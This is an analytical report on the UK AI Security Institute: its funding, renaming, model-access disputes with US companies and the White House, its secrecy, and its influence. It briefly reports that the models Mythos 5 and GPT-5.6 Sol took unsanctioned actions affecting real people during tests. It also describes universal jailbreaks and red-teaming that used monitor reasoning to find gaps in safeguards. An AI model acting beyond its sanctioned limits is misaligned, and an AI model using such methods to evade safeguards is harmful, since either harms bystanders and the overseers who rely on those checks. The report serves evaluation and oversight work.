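# How the UK AI Security Institute's research and evaluations have been received and used

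## What the institute publishes and how it is regarded

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research body inside the British government that tests advanced AI models and studies the risks they pose. It concentrates on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Much of its work is pre-deployment testing, which means examining a model before its developer releases it. AISI publishes some of its findings and briefs officials on more of them, but it cannot give orders to companies.

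The institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, launched in June 2023 to build an AI research team within government. The team was small at first, with 14 researchers according to a 2023 ministerial answer republished by Parallel Parliament. In November 2023, around the time of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, the first state body of its kind. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) on 14 February 2025. AISI was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until July 2026, when Andy Burnham's new government broke up the department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026).

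AISI has no statutory powers to test models, so it relies on developers agreeing to give it access. In *Our First Year* (November 2024), Ilott and Leung, then the institute's director and chief technology officer, stressed that its tests are not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorses a model as safe. They also reported that the government planned to put AISI on a statutory footing, which they called critical to its power and independence. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, the minister, Clark, replied in *AI Security Institute* (2025) that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use by the existing regulators. In November 2026, *Guardrails for growth*, a cross-party report by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, still listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in British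 AI policy.

### Tests, papers, software and trend reports

AISI's test results are its best-known output. It had evaluated 16 models by November 2024 and more than 30 by the end of 2025, according to *Our 2025 year in review* by Beaumont (2025), who was then its director. Ilott and Leung described the methods. Automated benchmarks use hundreds of questions to assess a model's abilities quickly. In red-teaming, specialists in a particular threat probe the model at length. Human uplift studies resemble clinical trials: novices or computer science students attempt a potentially harmful task with an AI model, and researchers measure whether the model helped them.

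Staff also attack a model's safeguards, the measures a developer adds so that the model refuses or blocks harmful requests. The most serious finding is a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards across a range of harmful requests. The process worked as intended for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025. Marta Granados Hernández reported in 2026 for CEPA (the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank) that AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses that would have let users develop biological weapons, and that these were fixed before release.

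AISI's research papers cover more than individual models. In 2025 it published its first paper in the journal *Science*, a study of how AI persuades people, with over 76,000 participants. The institute's main software is Inspect, an open-source program for building and running tests of AI models. In November 2024 it released dozens of ready-made tests for Inspect.

The institute also publishes trend reports. The first Frontier AI Trends Report came out in December 2025 and drew on two years of testing. A common measure in such work is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, with length measured by how long a human expert needs. For example, a model with a one-hour time horizon at 50% succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert an hour. The doubling time is how many months the time horizon takes to double.

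AISI gives most of its advice to government privately, in briefings and exercises, but some of it is public. In late November 2026 its current directors published an open letter to the prime minister, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

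### Money and staff

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has a reputation as the best-resourced government evaluator of AI in the world. It advertises £66 million in funding per financial year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing capacity. In its annual report for the year to March 2026, DSIT (2026) also put technical staff at over 100, but this is weak confirmation because the figure comes from the permanent secretary's opening statement, where the department was describing its own institute. DSIT set aside £240 million for AISI within a four-year research budget. That averages £60 million a year, so the advertised sum is about a tenth higher. The difference could reflect a different year or money from outside the research budget.

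Comparable funding figures for other countries are scarce and uneven. The closest counterpart is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency NIST and called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill* gives the amount Congress allotted it. For Australia, the figure is a government commitment cited on the personal blog hey.paris. The Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network*, a comparison of institutes, includes the early British funding.

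| Body | Period | Funding | Technical staff | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK taskforce, then AISI | From 2023 | £100 million announced | 14 researchers (2023) | Centre for Future Generations; Parallel Parliament |
| AISI, own figure | Per financial year | £66 million | Over 100 | AI Security Institute |
| AISI, government accounts | 2026–27 to 2029–30 | £240 million in total | Over 100 (2025–26) | DSIT |
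| CAISI (US) | Fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million | No figure | Federal Budget IQ |
| Australia's institute | Initial commitment | A$29.9 million | No figure | hey.paris |

Since a pound is worth more than a dollar, AISI's yearly funding is at least six times the $10 million maximum that Congress earmarked for CAISI. Some of that gap comes from how the money is counted. The $10 million was for expanding NIST's AI work through CAISI, and NIST had at least $55 million for AI research and measurement as a whole. CEPA noted that the US government has also run a separate, classified benchmarking process since June 2026. Tech Jacks Solutions, a company blog, described a bipartisan draft bill from June 2026 that would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029. At anything like recent exchange rates, that would give CAISI more funding than AISI. The bill was only a draft, though, and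 Congress would still have to appropriate the money after authorising it.

Australia has committed roughly £15 million in total, about a quarter of what AISI gets in one year. France and Japan had announced no budgets for their institutes when the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, compiled its own comparison, *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers*. China now has an institute too, but none of these comparisons covers it. The claim that AISI is the "best resourced" institute is therefore well supported against the United States and Australia, and probable but unproven against the rest.

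AISI also holds that title in a field with little money. In a Lords debate in July 2026, reported in Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*, the Liberal Democrat peer Mike Dixon put the leading companies' spending on AI at about £500 billion for the year. AISI's budget is less than one seven-thousandth of that.

### Who praises it, and on what grounds

Praise for the institute from inside government is plentiful, but it is weak evidence because it comes from those who ran the institute or were responsible for it. Ilott and Leung called it "world leading" after its first year. DSIT called it the leading government capability in the world for AI safety and security research. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, used "world leading" again in September 2026, in the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

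Outside assessments deserve more attention, though some are more independent than others. In *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, a November 2025 piece for the international law blog Opinio Juris, Rachovitsa called AISI "the only well-resourced institute" and credited it with the largest team in the field. Rachovitsa, a human rights lawyer at Nottingham, is a severe critic of the institute's recent direction, so this praise carries some weight. It concerns the institute's size, access and breadth of testing, and the piece does not address whether the tests give right answers.

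CEPA's article goes further and puts the British institute "out ahead" of its counterparts. It cites the GPT-5 findings and AISI's publication, within a week, of an evaluation of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. AISI was the only non-American body with access to that model. These are good grounds, but Granados Hernández held a Google policy fellowship, AISI tests Google's models among others, and the article's main interviewee, Herbie Bradley, helped set the institute up. The article also credits AISI with publishing its methods and findings openly, although Ilott and Leung had written that they could not release all their results.

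Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) judged AISI "highly effective" in their Tech Policy Press article *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, because it had found dozens of vulnerabilities before models came out, safety non-profits had adopted its tools, and it had drawn technical talent into government on lower pay than the private sector offers. The article's links for these claims lead to DSIT's annual report, AISI's own blog and the Civil Service Commission. The apparently independent verdict therefore relies heavily on the institute's and the government's own account, though that doesn't make the claims false. The Commons committee had less reason to flatter AISI, since its report is largely a list of what British policy lacks, but it still called the institute an "internationally recognised centre of expertise".

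These assessments mostly establish that AISI is large, skilled and useful to the people it works with. Its big budget pays for more tests but does not make its forecasts accurate. Some of its strengths also count against its independence. Its senior scientists came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which CEPA regarded as a reason companies trust it, though a sceptic could see it as a sign that the institute is too close to them. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued that evaluation must be "insulated from industry partnerships" (Khlaaf, in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*). Khlaaf particularly feared that superficial checks would clear AI systems for military use. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) reported that, in the same week as the institute's change of name, the government had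 agreed to explore using Anthropic's Claude in public services. The government was thus a prospective customer of a company whose models it was testing.

AISI is also close to ministers. Until September 2026 Jade Leung was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, and a minister told the Lords that the institute would join the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. These ties probably help its warnings reach the top of government, but they also mean that it does not operate at arm's length. Nothing here suggests that anyone distorted a test result, but the case for AISI's independence needs support from something other than its budget.

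### The change of name

Kyle announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) said in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee that the institute would study serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office.

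Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, was "deeply concerned" that the government had removed bias from the institute's remit. In The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Birtwistle pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and doubted that anyone else in government had a plan to deal with such harms. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the move a "disappointing downgrade" of ethics. ITIF instead complained in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025) that the institute still focused on narrow risks when it could have become a hub for putting AI to use.

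One of the government's two replies was that little had changed. In a written statement, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) said the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on", and AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, also said the focus had been on security from the start. Security may well have been the larger part of the work all along, but the institute's remit had also included bias, which the government removed. Sunak had promised in 2023 that the institute would explore all the risks, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. Meyer found that it had invited grant applications on the manipulation of public opinion and on bias in transport and emergency services. As late as November 2024, Ilott and Leung listed impacts on society among the subjects of its tests.

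Some critics also overstated their case. Meyer thought AISI no longer seemed concerned with AI escaping human control, yet Kyle's letter ended on that danger, and the institute still lists alignment, control and autonomy among its research areas. Rachovitsa wrote that AISI now looks only at security risks, though the same list includes human influence and societal resilience, and the persuasion study in *Science* dates from the year of the change. Rachovitsa's point about vocabulary is better supported, since the institute dropped "unequal outcomes" from its public materials and changed "societal impacts" to "societal resilience". The evidence suggests that AISI kept studying the effects of AI on society that resemble threats but stopped studying those that concern fairness.

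Kyle's other reply was that DSIT dealt with bias elsewhere, through a grant scheme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and through its work on AI assurance, which is meant to help the economy adopt AI responsibly. Neither, as Kyle described them, involves testing frontier models for bias. In May 2026 the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds made a sharper version of the complaint that AISI's tests do not address ordinary harms. In an exchange recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, she told the Commons that the institute's pre-release analysis had not prevented the chatbot Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images. The minister answered that some of those images were already illegal and that the government would enforce the law. That answer is fair but limited, and AISI could not have blocked Grok's release whatever its remit. Kyle's answer about where the work on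 bias belonged is weaker now, because the department he pointed to no longer exists and the Cabinet Office's account of where its functions went does not show where that work went.

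## Voluntary access and unpublished results

AISI's reliance on developers for early access to models dates from the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024), Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had committed to give the institute early access to their latest models so that it could test them for risks. The commitment was not legally binding and left practical details unsettled. In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that companies were asking how long the tests would take, which mattered because a slow test could delay a launch.

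### The access dispute of 2024

In April 2024 Politico reported that the promise was not working. OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models, and four people close to the matter said neither had let AISI test them first. Anthropic had released its newest models in March, also without prior testing by AISI.

The companies' objections differed. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, doubted that each country needed its own tests. He complained of companies "jumping through hoops" in every jurisdiction and said that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement", but said that Anthropic was working with AISI on how to do it. AISI could address Clark's objection, but not Clegg's, by getting better at testing.

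In May, the Ada Lovelace Institute wrote that three of the four major developers had failed to provide the access AISI had asked for, but it relied on press reports, so this is not independent confirmation. It also interviewed dozens of people who work on evaluations and found that even when companies granted access, evaluators could usually only send prompts to the model through a programming interface and could not inspect the training data. It warned of a "bait-and-switch", in which a company submits one version of a model and sells another with different safety features. AISI also could not block a release or attach conditions to it, even if it found something alarming.

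Access improved without any change in the law. Later in 2024, the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* reported "several pre-deployment tests", and late that year the institute tested models jointly with its US counterpart. According to *Early lessons*, a light, automated round of testing takes one to two weeks, including checks and reporting. If that raises concerns, a standard round with some manual work takes another week or two, and a full examination by specialists can take several weeks.

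eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported that by July 2026 Narayan, the AI minister, had told a Commons committee that AISI was getting early access to the recent core models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. Two of those three had been holdouts in Politico's story. Meta, the third holdout, and Elon Musk's xAI were not on the minister's list. The critics of 2024 were therefore right about access at the time, but too pessimistic about what voluntary agreements could achieve with the companies willing to make them.

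### The interruption of 2026

The next threat to access was a US licensing rule. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to obtain licences before releasing its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person. The defence think tank RUSI noted in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that the order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to the University of Surrey, Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone until the US government lifted the controls on 1 July. In July the Commons science committee warned that Britain "may not be able to count even on its allies" for access, as quoted in the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026).

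Anthropic then launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI, although American testers had it. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute before a release. Anthropic partly explained this in its announcement, saying that the model was available only to a set of US organisations and that the company was working with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad. The Cabinet Office said only that AISI continued to collaborate closely with Anthropic and others.

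A fuller explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Politico relied on two unnamed sources, one of them a senior administration official, and that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. The senior official said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, which is a coherent reason to delay a model that is good at finding security flaws. The same official also said it was "because they're American companies", which amounts to claiming that the US should go first whatever the risk.

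Anthropic was probably following US wishes that were not yet public when it restricted Mythos 5.1, but neither the company nor the White House has confirmed this. Politico wrote that Anthropic appeared to have agreed to the request so far, and the official described the practice as existing policy for every new frontier model. Butcher (2026) later wrote in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the White House's order had prompted Anthropic to restrict the model. The dates leave some doubt, since the request became public more than three weeks after the launch. AISI had also tested OpenAI's Astra model in the week of its release at the start of September, so either the policy was not yet being applied to OpenAI or American reviewers had already finished with Astra.

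It is also unclear which other models the request affected. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) linked it to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story, referred only to "new models". If Kelly is right, the companies had launched all three before the request was reported. AISI could then have tested them as an ordinary customer, but without the early and special access that make its tests useful. OpenAI declined to comment, so it is not known whether it complied. Outsiders also could not judge what the American review involved because, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), the White House had not published the testing framework it completed in August.

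On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request after private lobbying by Narayan. Other outlets repeated the story but added little evidence for it. In The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), Reuters attributed it to the Telegraph and had no reply from the administration or the companies. If the report is correct, American developers may again share unreleased models with AISI, but they are not obliged to, and the White House could presumably make the same request again.

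### What the institute keeps back

The complaint about secrecy is separate, because AISI could have complete access and still publish nothing. The UK government's founding document for the institute, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, said that governments had a key role in providing "publicly accountable evaluations". AISI was more guarded in practice from the start. By February 2024 the trade association techUK (2024) was telling its members that AISI would not disclose detailed results or methods, to prevent manipulation. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, acknowledged that the institute had so far "primarily shared our results within government channels and with AI companies".

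AISI does not publish the names of many of the models it tests, its more dangerous test tasks, or its full results. The first results it published, in May 2024, were for unnamed models. Its December 2025 trends report gave "a selection of aggregated testing results" and used private sets of chemistry and biology questions.

AISI has mostly good reasons for secrecy. It handles companies' commercial secrets, along with information about how to misuse models and remove their safeguards. Staff see such material only if they need it, and each company and pre-deployment exercise has a code name. AISI also does not want to reveal its full testing methods to the companies, and asks them to guarantee that they will not log its tests. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a critic, has observed that developers can game an evaluation by training a model on the questions, which is another reason to keep the questions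 private. But these reasons do not explain why AISI can't publish more of its results for models that have been on sale for a year.

Withholding the names of tested models makes AISI's results less useful to outsiders, including one of the trends report's best-known findings. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart and found that a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took about 40 times as much expert effort on the second, which it called "Model B". If one company made both systems, its safeguards got much better. If two companies made them, the difference may mean only that one was more careful than the other, and AISI itself says that safeguards vary hugely between providers. Readers cannot tell which explanation is right, and a business cannot use the finding to decide which model to buy.

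Outsiders cannot check the tests either. *Early lessons* describes a sensible safeguard in which staff write down their methods and expected headline claims before a test begins, and research directors and outside advisers review these plans. Researchers in other fields publish such plans so that anyone can see whether they changed their methods or claims after seeing the results. AISI described its version as preparation for its own teams, so the public has to trust the reviewers.

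The government sometimes won't say which models AISI has seen. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had provided early access to their latest models, as Google DeepMind had for Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on testing, according to Westminster Brief. That answer weakened a debate in May, when Anneliese Dodds told the Commons that AISI's pre-release analysis had not prevented Grok's sexualised images. She assumed there had been such an analysis. If AISI never saw Grok, the problem was access, but if it did, either its tests missed the problem or xAI ignored its advice. Each possibility calls for a different remedy, and Parliament did not have the information to choose between them.

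MPs have had trouble getting a meeting with the institute. On 7 September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, to complain that a meeting it had requested in July was still unconfirmed after almost two months. The committee called the meeting central to its inquiry. Slow replies matter less than unpublished results, but private briefing of Parliament is the obvious substitute for publication, and in this case it was not working well.

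### Whether goodwill softens the findings

An evaluator has a motive to avoid offending companies that can deny it access. The evaluators who spoke to the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2024 thought that current practice served companies better than the public or regulators, although they were describing the whole field, not AISI alone. AISI has also described itself as a potential "constructive partner" to developers, a term inspectors do not usually use for themselves.

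If the need to keep companies' goodwill does soften AISI's work, AISI is more likely to leave information out than to make false statements. The missing names in the trends report don't show whether this has happened. AISI may have withheld them to please companies with weak safeguards, but it could equally have done so to avoid telling criminals which system is easiest to misuse.

Findings about named models are better evidence. According to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that AISI's April 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos had drawn interest from other countries. That evaluation is only weak evidence against softening, since a report that a hacking model is good at hacking may help its maker as much as it hurts. Stronger evidence came in August, when AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned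 actions affecting real people and organisations during a test. The finding embarrassed both Anthropic and AISI, which was running the test. Anthropic did not dispute it and published its own investigation, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), alongside a further report from AISI.

Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI four weeks after that August report. It may have done so in retaliation for the report, but this is unlikely, because AISI had also reported unsanctioned actions by an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI still let AISI test Astra. The American request is a better explanation for Anthropic's decision.

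Goodwill may also improve the findings, because it brings deeper access than a legal order would. *Early lessons* explains that, to learn the most a model can do, AISI needs a version trained to be helpful but not to refuse harmful requests. It also needs to switch off safeguards and train the model further, and it wants regular talks with the developer's own testers, who know how to get the best out of the model and can share internal results for comparison. eWEEK noted that AISI disabled the developers' cyber safeguards for the tests behind the August report. A law could require a company to hand over a model, and perhaps documents, but it would be much harder to require engineers to be candid. The fixes OpenAI made after AISI found biological-weapons weaknesses in GPT-5, described in CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, also came out of a working relationship.

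This argument shows that cooperation is valuable, but not that it depends on having no law. Drug companies work closely with their regulators on the design of trials, as the Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out, and the regulators can still refuse to approve the drug. A legal right that AISI seldom used might leave the friendly arrangements in place, or it might make company lawyers cautious about every conversation. No country has tried this with a body quite like AISI, so it is hard to be confident either way.

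AISI's publications show little sign that it tones down what it says about models it names. The selection of models and results is a more serious worry, because companies decide whether AISI sees a model, and outsiders cannot tell how far the institute's publication choices reflect security rather than tact towards companies.

### Proposals for a power to compel access

The Ada Lovelace Institute has pressed for legal powers since it published *Safety first?*, which called for AISI and existing regulators to be able to demand models, training data and documents, and to block unsafe releases. It proposed requiring companies to give this access as a condition of doing business in Britain, a market of nearly 70 million people. It also warned that established safety regimes typically cost more than £100 million a year, that a regime for AI could cost more because of the skills and computing power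 it needs, and that the industry might have to pay through fees or levies.

By July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute was asking for a dedicated AI regulator that would compel access for testing, set conditions for public release and intervene when testing identified harms (MLex, *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group*, 2026). It praised AISI's technical ability as world-class, but argued that AISI's separation from any regulator left a gap between finding a risk and preventing it. Ritchie made the same case in August in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, arguing that AISI can advise a developer to reduce a serious risk but has no power to respond if the developer declines.

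Part of Narayan's defence was that AISI already had early access to the main models of three leading companies, so a law would add little there. The government also argues, as Narayan repeated in April in an answer published by Westminster Brief, that rules should mostly apply where people use AI, while AISI builds the evidence about risks. The Ada Lovelace Institute partly agrees. It has long argued that testing a model in a laboratory reveals little about the safety of the products built on it, and that regulators need to examine AI where it is used. But regulation at the point of use deals poorly with a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, since that person will not be using it in a regulated clinic or bank. The minister told the committee that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach.

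September's events strengthened the case against relying on goodwill, but gave less support to the proposed remedy of a statutory power. The immediate obstacle was the US government, and a British law cannot easily make an American company defy the White House. A rule tied to release in Britain would also not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was offering only to American organisations. The University of Surrey's proposal that Britain negotiate guarantees of access between governments, and stop depending on commercial contracts, is better suited to that problem. A statutory power would be more useful against a company that sells its model in Britain but prefers not to have it tested, as several did in 2024.

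Narayan's tone had changed by October. In a speech planned for the day after the reported American reversal, the minister was to say that frontier companies could not be left to regulate themselves. The accompanying amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as Butcher described them, would require operators of critical infrastructure to report AI-related security breaches, but would not give AISI a right of access to models.

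## Influence on the US centre, other institutes, companies and ministers

AISI's influence depends on others choosing to use its work, and some clearly have. The US centre runs tests on AISI's software, and OpenAI and Anthropic changed their safeguards after AISI attacked them in tests. It is harder to show that AISI served as the model for institutes abroad, or that its warnings set British policy.

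### The US centre

The similarities between CAISI and AISI are weak evidence that the American centre copied the British institute. Both test models before release, and both dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025. But the two governments announced their institutes in the same month, November 2023, according to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), and the British taskforce that became AISI had only a few months' head start. AISI changed its name first, but the American change came under the Trump administration, which had its own reasons for playing down safety. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that the centre was expected at the time to turn to speeding up AI.

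Formal cooperation began on 1 April 2024, when the UK and US governments signed a memorandum of understanding. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *US and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* (2024), it took effect immediately, and the institutes planned a joint test of a publicly accessible model. In *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, the US Department of Commerce promised information-sharing and exchanges of expert staff. The British minister's statement to Parliament, *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024), gave the aim as an "interoperable programme of work". In May, AISI announced an office in San Francisco, partly to stay close to the Americans.

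Ilott and Leung reported that the institutes had run several joint exercises by November 2024. Two of these, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1, became public at the end of that year. The institutes tested both models' abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development. They also tested Sonnet's safeguards, which publicly known jailbreaks bypassed in most cases. o1 solved some cryptography challenges that the earlier models used for comparison could not solve. Each institute ran its own tests before they pooled the findings, so the exercises are good evidence of cooperation but weak evidence that either institute adopted the other's methods.

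Better evidence comes from Inspect, AISI's testing software. A test in Inspect has three parts. The first is a set of tasks, such as questions with known answers or a practice computer with a secret code hidden on it. The second, called a solver, attempts the tasks. It can be a model answering once or an agent, which is a model that can use tools and take many steps. The third is a scorer, which marks the result, for example by checking whether the agent found the code. Because the parts are separate, a tester can run the same tasks on a new model, or swap in new tasks, without rebuilding the rest.

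CAISI used AISI's Inspect software when it evaluated DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model, in April 2026. It ran the agent tests with ReAct, an agent included in Inspect that alternates between reasoning about a task and using a tool. CAISI chose the tests and set the limits on how much text the agent could process. According to *Caisi states open models lag behind the American frontier*, a repost of the centre's report, CAISI developed one of the tests itself, a software engineering benchmark called PortBench.

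The two bodies divided the work similarly in July 2026, when they jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after the model's release and before Moonshot was due to make its weights, the files needed to run it, available for download. In one test, ExploitBench, a model has to turn known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. The other, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network in which an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The American average on ExploitBench below is from *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The other results are from the assessment.

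| Measure | Who built the test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 (China) | Leading US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | Carnegie Mellon University | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| ExploitBench tasks ending in the most severe kind of attack | Carnegie Mellon University | 0 of 41 | No figure | 20 of 41 |
| Steps completed in The Last Ones | AISI | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

The assessment also placed Kimi K3 on a chart of American and Chinese progress, which CAISI contributed. The chart uses a method adapted from educational testing to combine results from many tasks into one score. A 400-point rise in that score means ten times the odds of solving a task. Kimi K3's position was uncertain because it was based only on ExploitBench.

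Shen's story in the South China Morning Post led with the American advantage, but another result was arguably more important for anyone defending a network. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not prevent the attempts. The model could probably attack a small, badly protected company if someone gave it a way in, but the result does not show that it could break into a well-run one, because the simulated network had no active defenders.

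CAISI has also developed its own agenda. In 2025 it reported its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models, which compared them with American models on performance, cost, security and adoption, and also examined censorship. It later evaluated three other Chinese models, Kimi K2 Thinking, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. AISI has tested Chinese models too, but its published comparison of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro was about hacking ability. Cost and adoption are natural subjects for a centre inside the US Department of Commerce, and there is no sign that CAISI took the idea of studying them from AISI.

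CAISI also does not depend on AISI for access to models. It signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to Axios. The British minister had not listed xAI among the companies giving AISI early access.

The US government has also influenced AISI, most clearly in 2026, when the White House asked companies to withhold new models from AISI. AISI has given CAISI useful software and a demanding hacking test, but the US government can affect which models AISI can access.

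### Other governments

AISI wanted a network of institutes from early on. In the *Fourth progress report* (May 2024), AISI's chair described a network that would share out the work and make it simpler for companies to deal with several countries. Such a network would have answered Nick Clegg's complaint about repeating tests in every jurisdiction. AISI also announced a partnership with Canada's institute, with plans for shared expertise and staff secondments.

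Ilott and Leung reported that ten members had joined the International Network of AI Safety Institutes by November 2024, just before its first meeting: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. At the time, British officials wanted governments to agree on which abilities AI models should not have, how to detect them, and how to respond if a model came close to having them.

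NIST now calls the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. Under that name, the network has published a list of key practices and open questions for measuring AI systems. This work is useful but narrower than the original plan. Governments with different views of AI will probably find it easier to agree on, though they may still disagree about what to do when a model fails a test.

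Cavanaugh and Camilleri make a stronger claim for British influence, writing that ten other countries have set up bodies like AISI, often with British help. The number looks slightly too high, since the network's ten founding members included Britain itself and the EU. They cite a government announcement that world leaders had agreed to form the network, which is better evidence of cooperation than of Britain helping to build particular institutes. AISI came first, so it would be surprising if none of the later institutes had learned from it, but their similar names and purposes do not show what they learned.

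There is firmer evidence that governments use Inspect, though few are named. Ilott and Leung wrote in 2024 that other governments and some leading developers used it. Two years later, Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that several national institutes and independent evaluators did, including in the US. CAISI's own report confirms its use in the US, but neither article identifies the other governments. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI agents, had built its own testing platform and then moved to Inspect. The move is a good sign of Inspect's quality, because METR had an alternative and the skills to maintain it.

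Testers can adopt Inspect without accepting AISI's judgements, even if they think AISI exaggerates the risks. It is free and saves months of engineering. Its main benefit to the field is that testers can repeat each other's work more easily. Cavanaugh and Camilleri hope it will become the industry standard, which would also give AISI lasting influence over how people build tests.

AISI has also reached governments through the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, a survey of evidence whose first edition appeared in May 2024. Thirty countries, the EU and the UN took part. AISI provided the secretariat, but the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the drafting team, so the report's conclusions should not count as AISI's.

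### Companies

The best-documented changes to commercial products resulted from tests in 2025. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, a law firm's summary of reports by OpenAI and Anthropic, describes how AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. The tests covered GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for a user on a computer.

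OpenAI gave AISI much more access than a customer gets. It supplied model versions not trained to refuse, and it let the testers read the reasoning of the automated monitor that checks for dangerous use. AISI's staff could therefore see why the monitor had flagged a request and look for gaps in its reasoning, whereas an ordinary attacker sees only a refusal. They tested in repeated rounds, so they could attack the revised safeguards as well as the originals.

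OpenAI responded to the dozen or more weaknesses that AISI found by changing the product, how it enforced its usage policies, and how it trained its classifiers, the smaller models that screen requests and answers. This account is more modest than CEPA's. A weakness in a safeguard lets someone obtain answers that the developer meant to block, but those answers may not be enough to build a weapon. Whittaker also does not confirm that OpenAI made all the fixes before release.

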